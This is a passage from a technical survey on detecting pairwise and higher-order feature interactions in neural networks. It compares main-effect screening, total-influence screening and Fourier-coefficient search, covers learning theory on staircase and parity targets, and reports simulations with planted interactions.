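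The three scores are special cases of one formula. If masks keep the other feature with probability p, the main effect is p for AND, 1 − p for OR and 1 − 2p for XOR. Removal uses p = 1, addition uses p = 0 and the usual random masks use p = 1/2. With p = 0.9, XOR has a main effect of −0.8 and is easy to find, while the main effect for OR shrinks to 0.1. Changing p doesn't change the network, so whether its interactions are hierarchical depends on the masking distribution as well as the network, and a claim that they are means little unless it specifies that distribution.

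Using removal and addition together would detect all three cases and take about 2n calls. With two features, this is guaranteed to detect an interaction, because the two scores differ by exactly the interaction and can't both be zero unless it is zero too. With three features, both scores can be zero despite an interaction. Suppose keeping A raises the output by 1 if B is present and lowers it by 1 if C is present. Then A has no effect in the empty input, in the full input or on average, although it takes part in two interactions as large as the one in AND. Oh's first stage, which ranks features by the difference between the two scores, also gives A a zero.

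### How many masks a main effect needs

A main effect may exist but be too small to detect. The following estimate of how many masks are required is an approximation derived for this comparison, not a published theorem.

An analyst can estimate the coefficient F of one feature by averaging f·xᵢ over N random masks. Every other term of the expansion, multiplied by xᵢ, is as likely to be positive as negative, so a term with coefficient F(T) adds F(T)²/N to the variance of the estimate. If the analyst fits some terms and subtracts them first, only the rest contribute. The standard error is then about √(V/N), where V is the variance of the output that the fitted terms leave unexplained.

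This error is present even though the network is deterministic. The noise variance and the interaction variance both raise the threshold for the two-stage lasso. The noise variance is zero here, but the interaction variance remains.

Among n features without any main effect, the largest estimate will be about √(2V ln(n)/N) by chance. A real coefficient stands out from these if it is larger, which requires

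N ≈ 2V ln(n)/F².

For 500 features, V = 1 and F = 0.05, this gives about 5,000 masks. A coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to an averaged main effect of 0.1, which is a tenth of the output's standard deviation if V accounts for nearly all of the output's variance. Halving F quadruples the number of masks, while doubling the number of features adds only about 11 per cent.

The same argument applies to pairs of features. The average of f·xᵢxⱼ over the same masks estimates a pair's coefficient with the same standard error, so each mask provides information about all pairs at once. Only the logarithm increases, because more candidates could look large by chance.

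| Sets under test, among 500 features | Number of sets | Masks needed for F = 0.05, V = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| single features | 500 | 5,000 |
| pairs among 40 survivors | 780 | 5,300 |
| all pairs | 124,750 | 9,400 |
| all triples | 20,708,500 | 13,500 |

Screening removes more than 99 per cent of the pairs but only 43 per cent of the model calls, and it saves those calls only if the analyst uses the same masks in both stages. With fresh masks for the second stage, the total is about 10,300 calls, more than testing every pair directly would take. Screening still saves arithmetic, but pairs require little of it. Testing 124,750 pairs with 9,400 masks takes about 1.2 billion multiplications, a trivial amount of computation next to thousands of calls to a language model. Triples take 280 billion, and for larger sets the arithmetic soon becomes the main obstacle.

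These counts mark the point where a coefficient of size F equals the largest chance value, so it has only about an even chance of standing out. A rigorous version comes from Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*. For an output between −1 and 1, they show that

N = (2/b²) · ln(2M/δ)

random queries estimate M coefficients to within b, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Separating 0.05 from zero with certainty requires b = 0.025. With δ = 0.05, this comes to about 49,400 masks for all sets of up to two features and 33,100 for the 780 pairs among the survivors. The guarantee is about five times as expensive as the rough estimate, and screening saves a third of the calls instead of 43 per cent.

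Eskenazis and Ivanisvili use these shared estimates to reconstruct a whole function. Their algorithm keeps every coefficient whose estimate exceeds a threshold and drops the others, without regard to hierarchy. If no interaction involves more than d features, the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas the classical bound of Linial, Mansour and Nisan grows as nᵈ·log n. However, the new bound grows faster than the classical one as the permitted squared error shrinks. For pairs, halving that error multiplies the new bound by eight.

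### When the main effect is smaller than the interaction

So far the main effects and the interactions have had coefficients of equal size. If the main effects are smaller, stage one can need more masks than testing all pairs directly. With 500 features, it needs fewer only if the main-effect coefficient is at least 0.73 times the pair's coefficient. In terms of averaged effects, the main effect must be at least 36 per cent of the interaction.

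AND and OR pass this test, with main effects half the size of the interaction. The invented example of "never" and "fails" does not, because its main effects are only 21 and 7 per cent of the size of the interaction. Strong hierarchy holds in this example, so a long enough first stage would succeed, but in a text of 500 words, finding "fails" by its main effect would take about 26 times as many masks as finding the pair directly.

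iFORM reduces V by adding interactions to the fit as it finds them, which makes weak main effects easier to detect. In a regression simulation by Hao and Zhang with 1,000 variables and 200 observations, iFORM kept all the important main effects in every run, while two-stage forward selection did so in 62 per cent of runs.

The second stage can also mask only the 40 survivors and leave the rejected features in place. This removes all the variance that comes from hiding the other 460 features. If V falls to a quarter, so does the number of masks needed. The interactions are then averages over the states of the survivors alone, with everything else present, and can differ from the averages over all masks.

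Screening without averaging takes the fewest calls. Screening by removal needs the 1,281 calls calculated earlier, far fewer than 5,300, because it compares outputs at a single reference, where other interactions add no noise. But it measures interactions only at that reference, so it misses OR, and the interaction it measures for a pair may change when some third feature is absent.

### When the variance is spread over all pairs

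The calculation changes if interactions are dense. Suppose the output has variance 1, and half of it is spread evenly over all 124,750 pairs of 500 features. Each pair then has a squared coefficient of about 0.000004, or a coefficient of about 0.002 in magnitude. With V = 1, the rough formula gives 5.9 million masks, which would take 68 days at one second per call. First subtracting everything except the pairwise terms from the output would halve both figures.

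Screening does not help here. Testing only the 780 pairs among the 40 features that pass would still take 3.3 million masks, because the coefficients of those pairs are just as small. Any method that estimates coefficients by averaging over random masks has the same problem.

Solving for all the coefficients jointly can do better. If the output had no interactions among three or more features, 125,251 suitable masks would determine every coefficient exactly, using as many calls as the exhaustive search. If those larger interactions accounted for a tenth of the variance, a joint fit would need roughly 700,000 masks. In both cases, all 124,750 pairs would turn out to be equally unimportant.

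It is much easier to detect this situation than to describe it pair by pair. Draw a random mask, then make a second copy that leaves each feature's state alone with probability ρ and redraws it otherwise. The average product of the two outputs is

Σ ρ^|T| · F(T)²,

summed over all sets T. Repeating this for several values of ρ gives at least a rough idea of how much variance belongs to single features, to pairs and to larger sets. Since it does not require finding any particular pair, it takes thousands of calls instead of millions. An analyst could use this check before deciding whether a search for pairs is worthwhile.

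Boundedness also limits how dense a function's interactions can be. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili rely on an inequality for outputs between −1 and 1 with no interactions above pairs. It bounds the sum of |F(T)| raised to the power 4/3 by a constant independent of n. If all 124,750 pairs have equal coefficients, their total variance is at most that constant raised to the power 3/2, divided by 353. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features, so a probability that depends only on single features and pairs cannot remain dense as inputs get longer. The limit is weaker for logits, which have no fixed range, and for outputs with interactions among more than two features.

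### Screening by total influence

A first stage can measure each feature's total influence instead of its main effect. The total influence of a feature is the sum of F(T)² over every set T that contains it, so it includes the main effect and all the feature's interactions. *A regularity lemma, and low-weight approximators, for low-degree polynomial threshold functions* (2009) calls this quantity the influence of a variable and uses "total influence" only for the sum over all variables.

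Each feature has a total influence of 1/8 for AND and OR and 1/4 for XOR, so XOR, the case that screening by main effects misses, scores highest. The terms in the total influence are all squares and cannot cancel, so even feature A from the example with B and C gets a positive score.

A function from Reing and colleagues shows the difference in a less artificial setting than XOR. It has four features, and its output is 1 if X₃ and X₄ are both 1 or if the four values are in sorted order, and −1 otherwise. All four main-effect coefficients have size 1/8, so a first stage based on them cannot rank the features. The pair X₃X₄ has the largest coefficient, with size 5/8. The coefficients they list give a total influence of 0.625 for each of X₃ and X₄ and 0.375 for each of X₁ and X₂, so ranking by total influence puts the right pair first.

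Reing and colleagues built this function into one network by hand and trained another to compute it. On a scale where 1 is the maximum error, their estimates of importance had no error on either network, while those of eight common attribution methods had errors of 0.08 to 0.19 on the hand-built network and 0.03 to 0.11 on the trained one. Reing and colleagues treat influence as the natural measure of importance for such functions, so methods designed to measure something else were at a disadvantage.

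One can estimate a feature's total influence by switching that feature on or off in a random mask and squaring the change in the network's output. The average of this square over many masks is four times the total influence. The two masks differ only in that feature, so every term without it cancels exactly and adds no noise. For XOR, one mask is enough because switching either feature always changes the output. For AND, the output changes only if the partner is present, so ten random masks all miss the feature with probability 1/1,024. Evaluating ten random masks and all 500 single-feature switches of each takes 5,010 calls, about as many as the main effects needed.

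The same idea is well established in the analysis of physical models, where the total influence divided by the variance is called a total Sobol index. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies Sobol indices to image classifiers. The method randomly perturbs regions of an image and measures the effect on the prediction, to capture interactions among regions that a one-at-a-time test would miss.

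Screening by total influence may discard nothing. In a real network, almost every word changes the output a little in some context, so an analyst has to set a threshold above zero. This works if a few features have much more influence than the rest, but fails if every feature interacts with something. In the dense case above, every feature has an influence of 0.002 from its 499 pairs. If the same half of the variance belonged instead to 250 pairs, with every feature in exactly one, each feature would still have an influence of 0.002 from its interactions, so an analyst could not use the scores to tell the two cases apart.

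But the two cases differ greatly for an analyst. Each of the 250 pairs has a coefficient of 0.045, and testing all pairs directly would find them with about 11,700 shared random masks.

A feature can also have high total influence because of its main effect alone. An analyst interested only in interactions can subtract the squared main-effect coefficient and rank features by the remainder. This also requires an estimate of the main effect, but some error in that estimate does little harm when the interactions are large.

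### Searching for large coefficients without hierarchy

Some algorithms find large coefficients for sets of any size without assuming hierarchy. Kushilevitz and Mansour published the best-known one in 1991, building on a result of Goldreich and Levin in cryptography. *Lecture 18* (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026) gives the algorithm and its proof for functions with outputs of −1 and 1. According to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016), Kushilevitz and Mansour's version covers any real-valued function of on-off inputs, so it can be applied to a logit.

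The search goes through the features in a fixed order and decides for each whether it belongs to the set. After k decisions, a branch stands for all sets that agree with the decisions so far. Its weight is the sum of their squared coefficients. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with no decisions, so that the branch includes every set.
2. Split the branch in two, with the next feature either in the set or out of it.
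3. Estimate the weight of each new branch.
4. Abandon a branch if its estimated weight is below three quarters of θ², where θ is the smallest coefficient of interest.
5. Continue until all features are decided, then estimate the coefficient of each surviving set and drop the small ones.

A set with a coefficient of at least θ contributes at least θ² to the weight of every branch that leads to it. If the estimates are accurate, the search will therefore find the set, even if all the smaller sets inside it have coefficients of zero, as in an XOR. For the first feature in the order, the weight of the "in" branch equals the feature's total influence, so the algorithm starts with the same test as the previous section and then refines it.

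This is practical because the algorithm can estimate a weight, which may be a sum over an enormous number of sets, without estimating each term separately. It draws one random state for the undecided features and two independent random states for the decided ones. It combines each decided state with the same undecided state, computes the two outputs, and gives each a sign according to the features that the branch includes. The average product of the two signed outputs equals the weight.

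The number of branches stays manageable because their weights at any stage add up to the average squared output. If that average is 1, at most 1/θ² branches can have a weight of θ² or more. With θ = 0.05 and 500 features, there are at most 400 such branches at each of 500 stages. Rubinfeld and Peng show that the number of queries is polynomial in n and 1/θ. With probability close to one, the final list contains every set with a coefficient of at least θ and no set with a coefficient below θ/2.

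A polynomial can still be a large number when each query is a call to a language model. A later version by Bshouty and colleagues, as *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) summarises it, needs on the order of

(n/θ²) · log(n/(δθ))

queries, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The first factor alone is 200,000 in this example, about 21 times the rough count for testing all pairs with shared random masks. That comparison favours the simpler method because it considers only pairs, while the algorithm searches all 2⁵⁰⁰ sets.

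Mansour and Sahar, in *Implementation Issues in the Fourier Transform Algorithm*, tested the original search on logical functions of about 40 variables. At θ = 0.03, they used 100 states of the undecided variables and 5,600 states of the decided ones for each estimate of a weight. That is 560,000 queries for one branch, or six and a half days at one second per query. Their functions took almost no computation to evaluate, so the number of queries was not an obstacle.

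Mansour and Sahar's experiments also show that a logically sound search can fail if its estimates are inaccurate. On a majority vote among 41 variables, their algorithm at first missed 8 of the 42 large coefficients, and 13.7 per cent of its predictions were wrong. One estimate was too low, so the algorithm abandoned a branch and everything below it. They then had the algorithm check that the weights of two branches added up to the weight of their parent branch, and estimate again if they did not. With this check, it found all 42 coefficients. Main-effect screening has no comparable check, because nothing in the main effects indicates that an interaction is missing.

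The SPEX method of Kang and colleagues also does not assume hierarchy, and it needs far fewer calls because it relies on sparsity and specially designed masks.

When inputs are measured on a continuous scale, such as numeric columns in a table, an analyst can change them slightly instead of hiding them. *Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues, 2016) uses this to find interactions before main effects. Its algorithm assumes that the output is a sum of a few functions of one variable and a few functions of two variables. Differentiating such a sum with respect to two different variables removes every term except the one that involves both. A nonzero result therefore reveals an interaction, whether or not either variable has a main effect.

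Computing this derivative for every pair would take many queries, so the algorithm takes advantage of sparsity. If a variable interacts with only a few others, its row in the table of second derivatives is almost entirely zero. Compressive sensing, a technique for recovering mostly-zero lists from a few random combinations of their entries, can then reconstruct the row from a few measurements. The algorithm repeats this at a grid of points chosen so that every pair of variables takes many combinations of values, because an interaction may appear only in part of the range. After finding the pairs, it looks for main effects among the remaining variables.

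Let k be the number of variables that matter, r the largest number of interactions any one variable has, and d the total number of variables. Tyagi and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers all terms with high probability using on the order of k·r·(log d)³ queries. An extended version, *Algorithms for Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (2016), reduces this to k·r·(log d)² by estimating the whole table of second derivatives at once. With random noise in the outputs, the first algorithm needs on the order of r⁵·k²·(log d)⁴ queries, so doubling r multiplies the count by 32.

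The extended version also analyses the special case in which no variable has more than one interaction. In that case, the algorithm can first identify the variables that matter from their individual slopes at many points, then search for pairs among them. Tyagi and colleagues note that this order is not guaranteed to work when interactions overlap. A plausible reason is that a feature's effects through two partners can cancel, as with A, B and C.

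These theorems only partly apply to networks. They require functions that are three times continuously differentiable, which excludes masks that switch words on and off. ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, do not strictly qualify either. An analyst would also have to rule out interactions among three or more variables, or treat them as noise and accept the much higher query count. Dense interactions are as much of a problem here as with random masks. If each of 500 variables interacts with all the others, k·r is 249,500 before any logarithmic factor, which is twice the number of pairs.

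## Learning theory on why training might favour interactions with main effects

An analyst can choose the masks, but whether interactions come with main effects depends on the function the network has learned. If training favoured functions whose interactions come with main effects, that would be a reason specific to networks for screening main effects first. Since 2021, theorists have studied the closely related question of whether a network learns a complicated term more easily when the target also contains simpler terms that lead up to it.

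In most of this work, the inputs x₁ to x_d are independent and each equal −1 or +1 with equal probability. The target y has a Fourier expansion as before, with inputs in place of masks, so x₁ has a main effect if the term x₁ has a nonzero coefficient. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a few random examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on them.

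### How one term leads to the next

A simplified calculation shows the mechanism. A hidden neuron computes a·σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d), where the w's and a are weights and σ is a fixed smooth curve. Early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero, the average change in wᵢ under squared error is proportional to

a · E[y · σ′(w·x) · xᵢ].

For small weights, σ′(w·x) is approximately σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w·x) + ½σ‴(0)(w·x)². Take the target y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and weights that start near zero:

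1. The constant σ′(0) contributes σ′(0)·E[y·xᵢ], which is proportional to the main effect of xᵢ. Only x₁ has one, so only w₁ grows.
2. Once w₁ is sizeable, the linear part contains w₁x₁. Multiplied by x₂, this matches the term x₁x₂ in the target, so w₂ receives a gradient of σ″(0)·w₁.
3. Once w₁ and w₂ are both sizeable, the quadratic part contains w₁w₂x₁x₂, and w₃ receives a gradient of σ‴(0)·w₁w₂.

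If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, the first two contributions are zero for every weight. Each of the three relevant weights then has a gradient proportional to the product of the other two, which are both tiny at the start.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a condition on the target. If a set of two or more features has a nonzero coefficient, at least one of the sets formed by removing a single feature must also have a nonzero coefficient. For a pair, this is weak hierarchy. The example above satisfies the condition although x₂ and x₃ have no main effects.

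They prove that a network can learn any such target with a number of examples and steps polynomial in the number of features, the number of terms, the inverse of the permitted error and a bound on how large or small the coefficients are. The proof uses an unusual deep network with sparse random connections, in which every neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. Training proceeds one neuron at a time, with random perturbations beforehand and removal of small weights afterwards. A neuron that receives only x₂ and a constant stays at zero, because x₂ is uncorrelated with the target. A neuron that receives x₁ learns it, and a later neuron that receives both x₁ and x₂ learns their product, because the product correlates with the remaining error.

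An experiment with a more standard network agrees with the theorem. A five-layer residual network trained by ordinary SGD on 30 features learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, and its Fourier coefficients appeared in order of set size. With the same settings, it did no better than a trivial guess when the target was the ten-feature product alone.

### The merged-staircase theorem

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, used a simpler network and found a necessary and nearly sufficient condition. A target has the merged-staircase property if its nonzero terms can be ordered so that each term adds at most one feature that is not in any earlier term. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property, but x₁x₂x₃ alone does not, because its only term adds three new features.

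The theorem concerns learning from a number of examples proportional to d, under these assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and enough neurons that each contributes only a small share of the output.
- The inputs are independent and uniform on −1 and +1, and the target depends on a fixed number of them, however large d becomes.
- Training minimises squared error and uses each example once. The number of steps times the step size stays bounded as d grows.

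The condition is necessary because the starting weights shrink as d grows, and in the limit all weights on the relevant features start at exactly zero. With the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the weight on x₁ grows, but the weights on x₂ and x₃ can each change only once the other is nonzero. Both stay at zero, so the network never learns the x₁x₂x₃ term.

The condition is only nearly sufficient because symmetry can prevent training from learning some targets that satisfy it. For example, if the target is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, with equal coefficients, training keeps the weights of x₃ and x₄ equal, so the network cannot learn which of them interacts with x₁. Such exceptions require exact relationships among the coefficients.

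A merged staircase can violate even weak hierarchy. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ is a merged staircase, but only x₁ has a main effect, so neither feature in x₂x₃ or x₃x₄ has one. A two-stage search under weak hierarchy would find x₁x₂ and stop. The weak version of RAMP could go on to find x₂x₃ and then x₃x₄, because selecting x₁x₂ brings x₂ into the formula and makes x₂x₃ a candidate. Gradient training therefore resembles these iterative searches more than screening by main effects. If training does favour merged staircases, that supports a search that updates its candidates after every discovery, but not one that permanently discards features at the start.

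### What a missing main effect costs

The 2022 theorem separates targets that need about d examples from those that need more, but does not quantify how many more. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed an answer based on a target's leap, which is the largest number of new features any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that a target with leap k takes about d^(k−1) steps of SGD, or d steps if k is 1, up to logarithmic factors.

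| Target | Do all pairs obey the hierarchy principle? | Leap | Steps, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | yes, strong form | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ | yes, weak form | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ | no | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | no | 2 | d |
| x₁x₂ | no | 2 | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | contains no pairs | 3 | d² |

Training time grows with the same power of the input dimension d for an isolated pair, whose features have no main effects, as for a staircase, whose features can be learned one at a time. Training is much slower only when three or more features have to be learned together. This is still a conjecture in general, but Abbe and colleagues prove a version for normally distributed inputs, a two-layer network whose layers are trained separately, and a restricted class of targets.

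Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proves a theorem for the isolated pair under more ordinary training, in which both layers of a ReLU network learn the target −x₁x₂ together. (ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative values with zero.) With standard minibatch SGD, d times a power of log d examples are enough to bring the average loss close to zero, while methods that keep the network's features fixed at their initial state need on the order of d².

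The calculation above suggests why the extra training time is only logarithmic in d. When the target is x₁x₂, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂ and vice versa, so the two weights can amplify each other exponentially from small random values. Growing from about 1/√d to a constant size takes time proportional to log d. The merged-staircase theorem excludes this target because it covers only bounded training times.

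This theory therefore gives little reason to expect hierarchy for pairwise interactions. A main effect helps a network learn an interaction sooner, but a network that trains somewhat longer learns the interaction without a main effect.

### Networks that learn parity

A parity is the product of k features that are each +1 or −1, so it equals +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. It is a pure interaction because every smaller set of features, including each single feature, has a coefficient of zero. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks learn parities of 2, 3 or 4 features hidden among 10, 20 or 30.

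They ran 15 configurations, from ordinary two-layer networks to single neurons with unusual activation functions, using batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three loss functions and three kinds of random starting weights. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small transformers and networks barely wide enough to represent the parity also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

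The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of features, with an exponent proportional to k. Ignoring constants, the leap formula gives about 30³ = 27,000 steps for a parity of 4 features among 30, and about 30⁹, or 20 trillion, for a parity of 10. This is consistent with the residual network's failure on the ten-feature product. The exponent increased on larger problems, so results from 30 features do not extend directly to inputs of hundreds of words.

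In most configurations, accuracy stayed at chance level for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant features grew steadily throughout the plateau. None of a million trials succeeded unusually early, as some would have if SGD had been searching at random. The gradient for a relevant feature depends on how strongly σ′(w·x) correlates with the product of the other k − 1 features in the parity. The gradient for an irrelevant feature depends on the correlation with a product of k + 1 features, and this correlation is typically smaller. The difference between the gradients is small, but it accumulates over many examples.

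Screening by main effects first fails completely on a network that has learned x₁x₂ if each mask switches features between −1 and +1. Both main effects are exactly zero, as with XOR, so using more masks does not help. Barak and colleagues leave open how often real language or programming tasks contain such subtasks.

### Features with no gradient at the start

A result for a different kind of model shows why a local search has difficulty finding an interaction without main effects. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) studies a model that multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight and feeds the results into kernel ridge regression, which fits flexible curves with a penalty on their complexity. A feature with weight zero does not affect the prediction, so learning the weights is a way of selecting features.

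They define a main effect broadly, as any dependence of the average response on the feature alone. If a feature has no main effect and all its interaction partners have weight zero, the derivative of the objective with respect to its weight can be zero. If every feature acts only through interactions, the point where all weights are zero is stationary, and a gradient method started exactly there never moves. Once the partners' weights are far enough from zero, the derivative is nonzero too, so every stationary point with such partner weights gives the feature a nonzero weight.

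The shape of a main effect can also matter. Suppose all effects are U-shaped, like that of X₁ in Turlach's example. With the Laplace kernel, which measures distance between inputs by absolute differences, the all-zero point is not stationary and the gradient reveals the features. With the Gaussian kernel, which uses squared differences, the point is stationary because only linear main effects contribute to the gradient there. Both kernels can approximate essentially any function, so the difference comes from the search rather than from what the model can represent.

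The best solution overall does include the features that act only through interactions, provided the penalty is small and the relevant features are independent of the irrelevant ones. The result describes the shape of the objective with unlimited data, not the path an algorithm takes. In Glasgow's setting, networks can leave such a point because they start from small random weights instead of exact zeros.

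### Layers as low-degree filters

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, approximate the training of a deep network by a sequence of explicit selection steps. They consider layer-by-layer training from very small weights, with the later layers starting far smaller than the earlier ones. To leading order, the neurons in a layer then depend on only two averages over the examples. With z as the vector of signals entering the layer, these are

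u = E[y·z] and C = E[y·z·zᵀ].

The vector u contains each signal's correlation with the target, and the matrix C contains the correlation of each product of two signals with the target. The layer amplifies the direction u and the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values. A nonlinear step then recombines what the layer has selected, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the new signals.

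In the first layer, the signals are the inputs. For y = x₁x₂, u is zero, but C has an entry of 1 for the pair and zeros elsewhere. Its two nonzero eigenvalues belong to the directions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so the layer selects exactly the two interacting features. With n examples, the random error in C is of the order of √(d/n), so some multiple of d examples is enough, which agrees with Glasgow's theorem. For y = x₁x₂x₃, both u and C are zero, so the first layer cannot select any features. This theory also treats triples differently from pairs and does not require a pair to have main effects.

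Dandi and colleagues tested the procedure on small photographs from CIFAR-10, with the task of distinguishing animals from vehicles. With few examples or few training steps, its test error was at least as low as that of layer-by-layer gradient descent. In some experiments they dropped u, because the directions from C were numerous and seemed to be enough. This suggests, but does not show, that pixels interact without main effects, because each direction combines many pixels and its square includes the squares of single pixels as well as products of two.

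A companion paper, *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026), studies targets that apply one quadratic function to the results of several others. With normally distributed inputs and no further transformation, such a target is uncorrelated with each individual input. With 100 inputs and 10 intermediate quantities, a layered procedure is predicted to need about 100,000 examples and a method with fixed features about 100 million, ignoring constants. The prediction for the layered procedure depends on an unproved conjecture about its first step, although simulations with 80 to 140 inputs agree with it.

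### Two phases in the order of interactions

The results so far concern the target function over all inputs. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead took a network at successive stages of training and measured interactions on individual inputs by masking features. They split the network's output into AND and OR interactions among any number of features. The order of an interaction is the number of features it contains.

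Their experiments covered image, text and 3D-shape classifiers, including the language model BERT on film-review sentences. For images, they masked ten randomly chosen patches. They counted an interaction as salient if its size was at least 3 per cent of the average difference between the outputs on the full and empty inputs.

Before training, random weights produce mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions fade and low-order ones come to dominate. In the second phase, interactions of increasing order appear. This phase begins at about the time the gap between test and training loss starts to widen, a sign of overfitting. Ren and colleagues also derive the two phases mathematically.

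The sequence from low to high orders resembles a staircase but is not evidence of hierarchy, because the measurements cover only the amount of interaction at each order, not whether the same features appear at successive orders. A network could produce the same curves by learning main effects of some features and pairwise interactions of others. Training far into the second phase affects screening more directly, because it gives the network more high-order interactions, which add variance to every estimate from random masks.

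The same line of work includes a theorem that a network has few salient interactions if its outputs remain fairly stable under masking. The bound on their number grows as a power of the number of features, with a measured exponent between 1.9 and 2.2. At 500 features, even the lower exponent gives about 134,000, which is more than the number of pairs, so the bound allows every pair to be salient. The interactions are few only relative to all 2⁵⁰⁰ sets of features.

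### Training inputs and masked inputs

The learning theorems average over the training distribution, while attribution usually holds one input fixed and averages over masks. These averages can disagree about the same function. Suppose that a network computes x₁x₂ exactly and the input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1. The result depends on the filler:

| Filler | Neither kept | One kept | Both kept | Main effect of each | Interaction |
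|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With −1 as the filler, the network behaves like XOR and screening fails. With 0, it behaves like AND, and screening can detect both features. With +1, masking changes nothing. The value 0 never occurs in the training data, so a real network that had learned the parity perfectly could still give a different output when 0 is the filler.

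Conversely, a function can obey strong hierarchy over the training distribution but have an interaction without main effects at a particular input. One example is x₁x₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2, which has leap 1. At the same input as before, with filler 0, its output is 0 with neither feature, −1/2 with either one alone and 0 with both. Each main effect is therefore zero, but the interaction is 1. A proof that training produces only hierarchical functions would therefore not guarantee that screening works on a given input.

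A proof that training often produces parities would not show that screening fails either. With filler 0, the feature x₁ in the parity has a main effect of +1/2 at the input (1, 1) and −1/2 at (1, −1). These effects cancel over the training distribution, so x₁ appears to have no main effect there, but an analyst who explains one input at a time would detect its effect at both inputs.

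## Simulations with planted interactions

When researchers plant interactions, they write the formula that generates the data, so they know which pairs are real. They can then measure recall (the share of real interactions that a method finds) and the share of its reported pairs that are false. Nobody can compute either figure for a network trained on film reviews, because there is no list of correct pairs to compare with.

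A simulation can't show how often real functions resemble its formula. If a method misses every interaction that lacks main effects, its average recall over a set of designs depends mostly on how many of those designs the researcher built with such interactions. Simulations are more useful for finding the conditions under which a method fails than for estimating how often it will fail in practice.

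Some simulations plant interactions in noisy data and test a regression method directly on that data. Others first train a flexible model on the data and then search that model for interactions. The second kind is closer to interaction attribution, but the model may learn something other than the planted formula.

### Interaction pursuit

Interaction pursuit, the method of Fan and colleagues, discards variables before it forms any pairs, as main-effect-first screening does, but it scores them differently. It ranks each variable by the correlation between its square and the square of the response. If Y = X₁X₂ and both variables average zero, a larger X₁ leaves the average of Y at zero but spreads its values further apart. Squaring turns that change in spread into a correlation. For independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, they prove that

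Cov(Xⱼ², Y²) = 2(βⱼ² + Σₖ γⱼₖ²).

The right-hand side is twice the sum of the squared coefficients of every term containing Xⱼ. It is the regression counterpart of a feature's total influence, and it is positive for any variable in an interaction, even one with no main effect. A separate ranking by ordinary correlation selects the main effects.

Fan and colleagues compared interaction pursuit with a main-effect-first screen, which ranks variables by their ordinary correlation with Y and pairs up those it keeps. With 200 observations of 2,000 variables, interaction pursuit kept 37 variables for interactions and 37 for main effects. The other screen kept the same total number of variables, at most 74. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each screen kept every planted term when the variables were independent and normal.

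| Planted formula, without noise | Hierarchy | Main effects first, 2,000 variables | Interaction pursuit, 2,000 variables | Main effects first, 5,000 variables | Interaction pursuit, 5,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X₁ + 2X₅ + 3X₁X₅ | strong | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| 2X₁ + 2X₁₀ + 3X₁X₅ | weak | 9 | 88 | 7 | 90 |
| 2X₁₀ + 2X₁₅ + 3X₁X₅ | none | 2 | 93 | 1 | 96 |
| 3X₁X₅ + 3X₁₀X₁₅ | none | 0 | 59 | 0 | 65 |

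The runs with 5,000 variables used 300 observations. Correlated variables gave similar results.

Every planted interaction has the same coefficient, so the main-effects-first screen does much worse below the first row because main effects are missing. The result in the second row is partly due to the version of the screen used in the comparison. That screen kept X₁ in every run and lost only X₅, so a version that followed weak hierarchy would have kept the pair, but it would have left about 145,000 pairs eligible instead of 2,701. In the last two rows, neither feature of a planted pair has a main effect, so the weak version would help little.

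Interaction pursuit does slightly worse under strong hierarchy, and noticeably worse with two pure interactions than with one. Its score multiplies Xⱼ² by Y², which can involve a product of six normal variables, and such products vary greatly from sample to sample. Fan and colleagues prove sure screening without hierarchy, but because of this variability, their result for normal variables requires the logarithm of p to grow more slowly than the seventh root of n.

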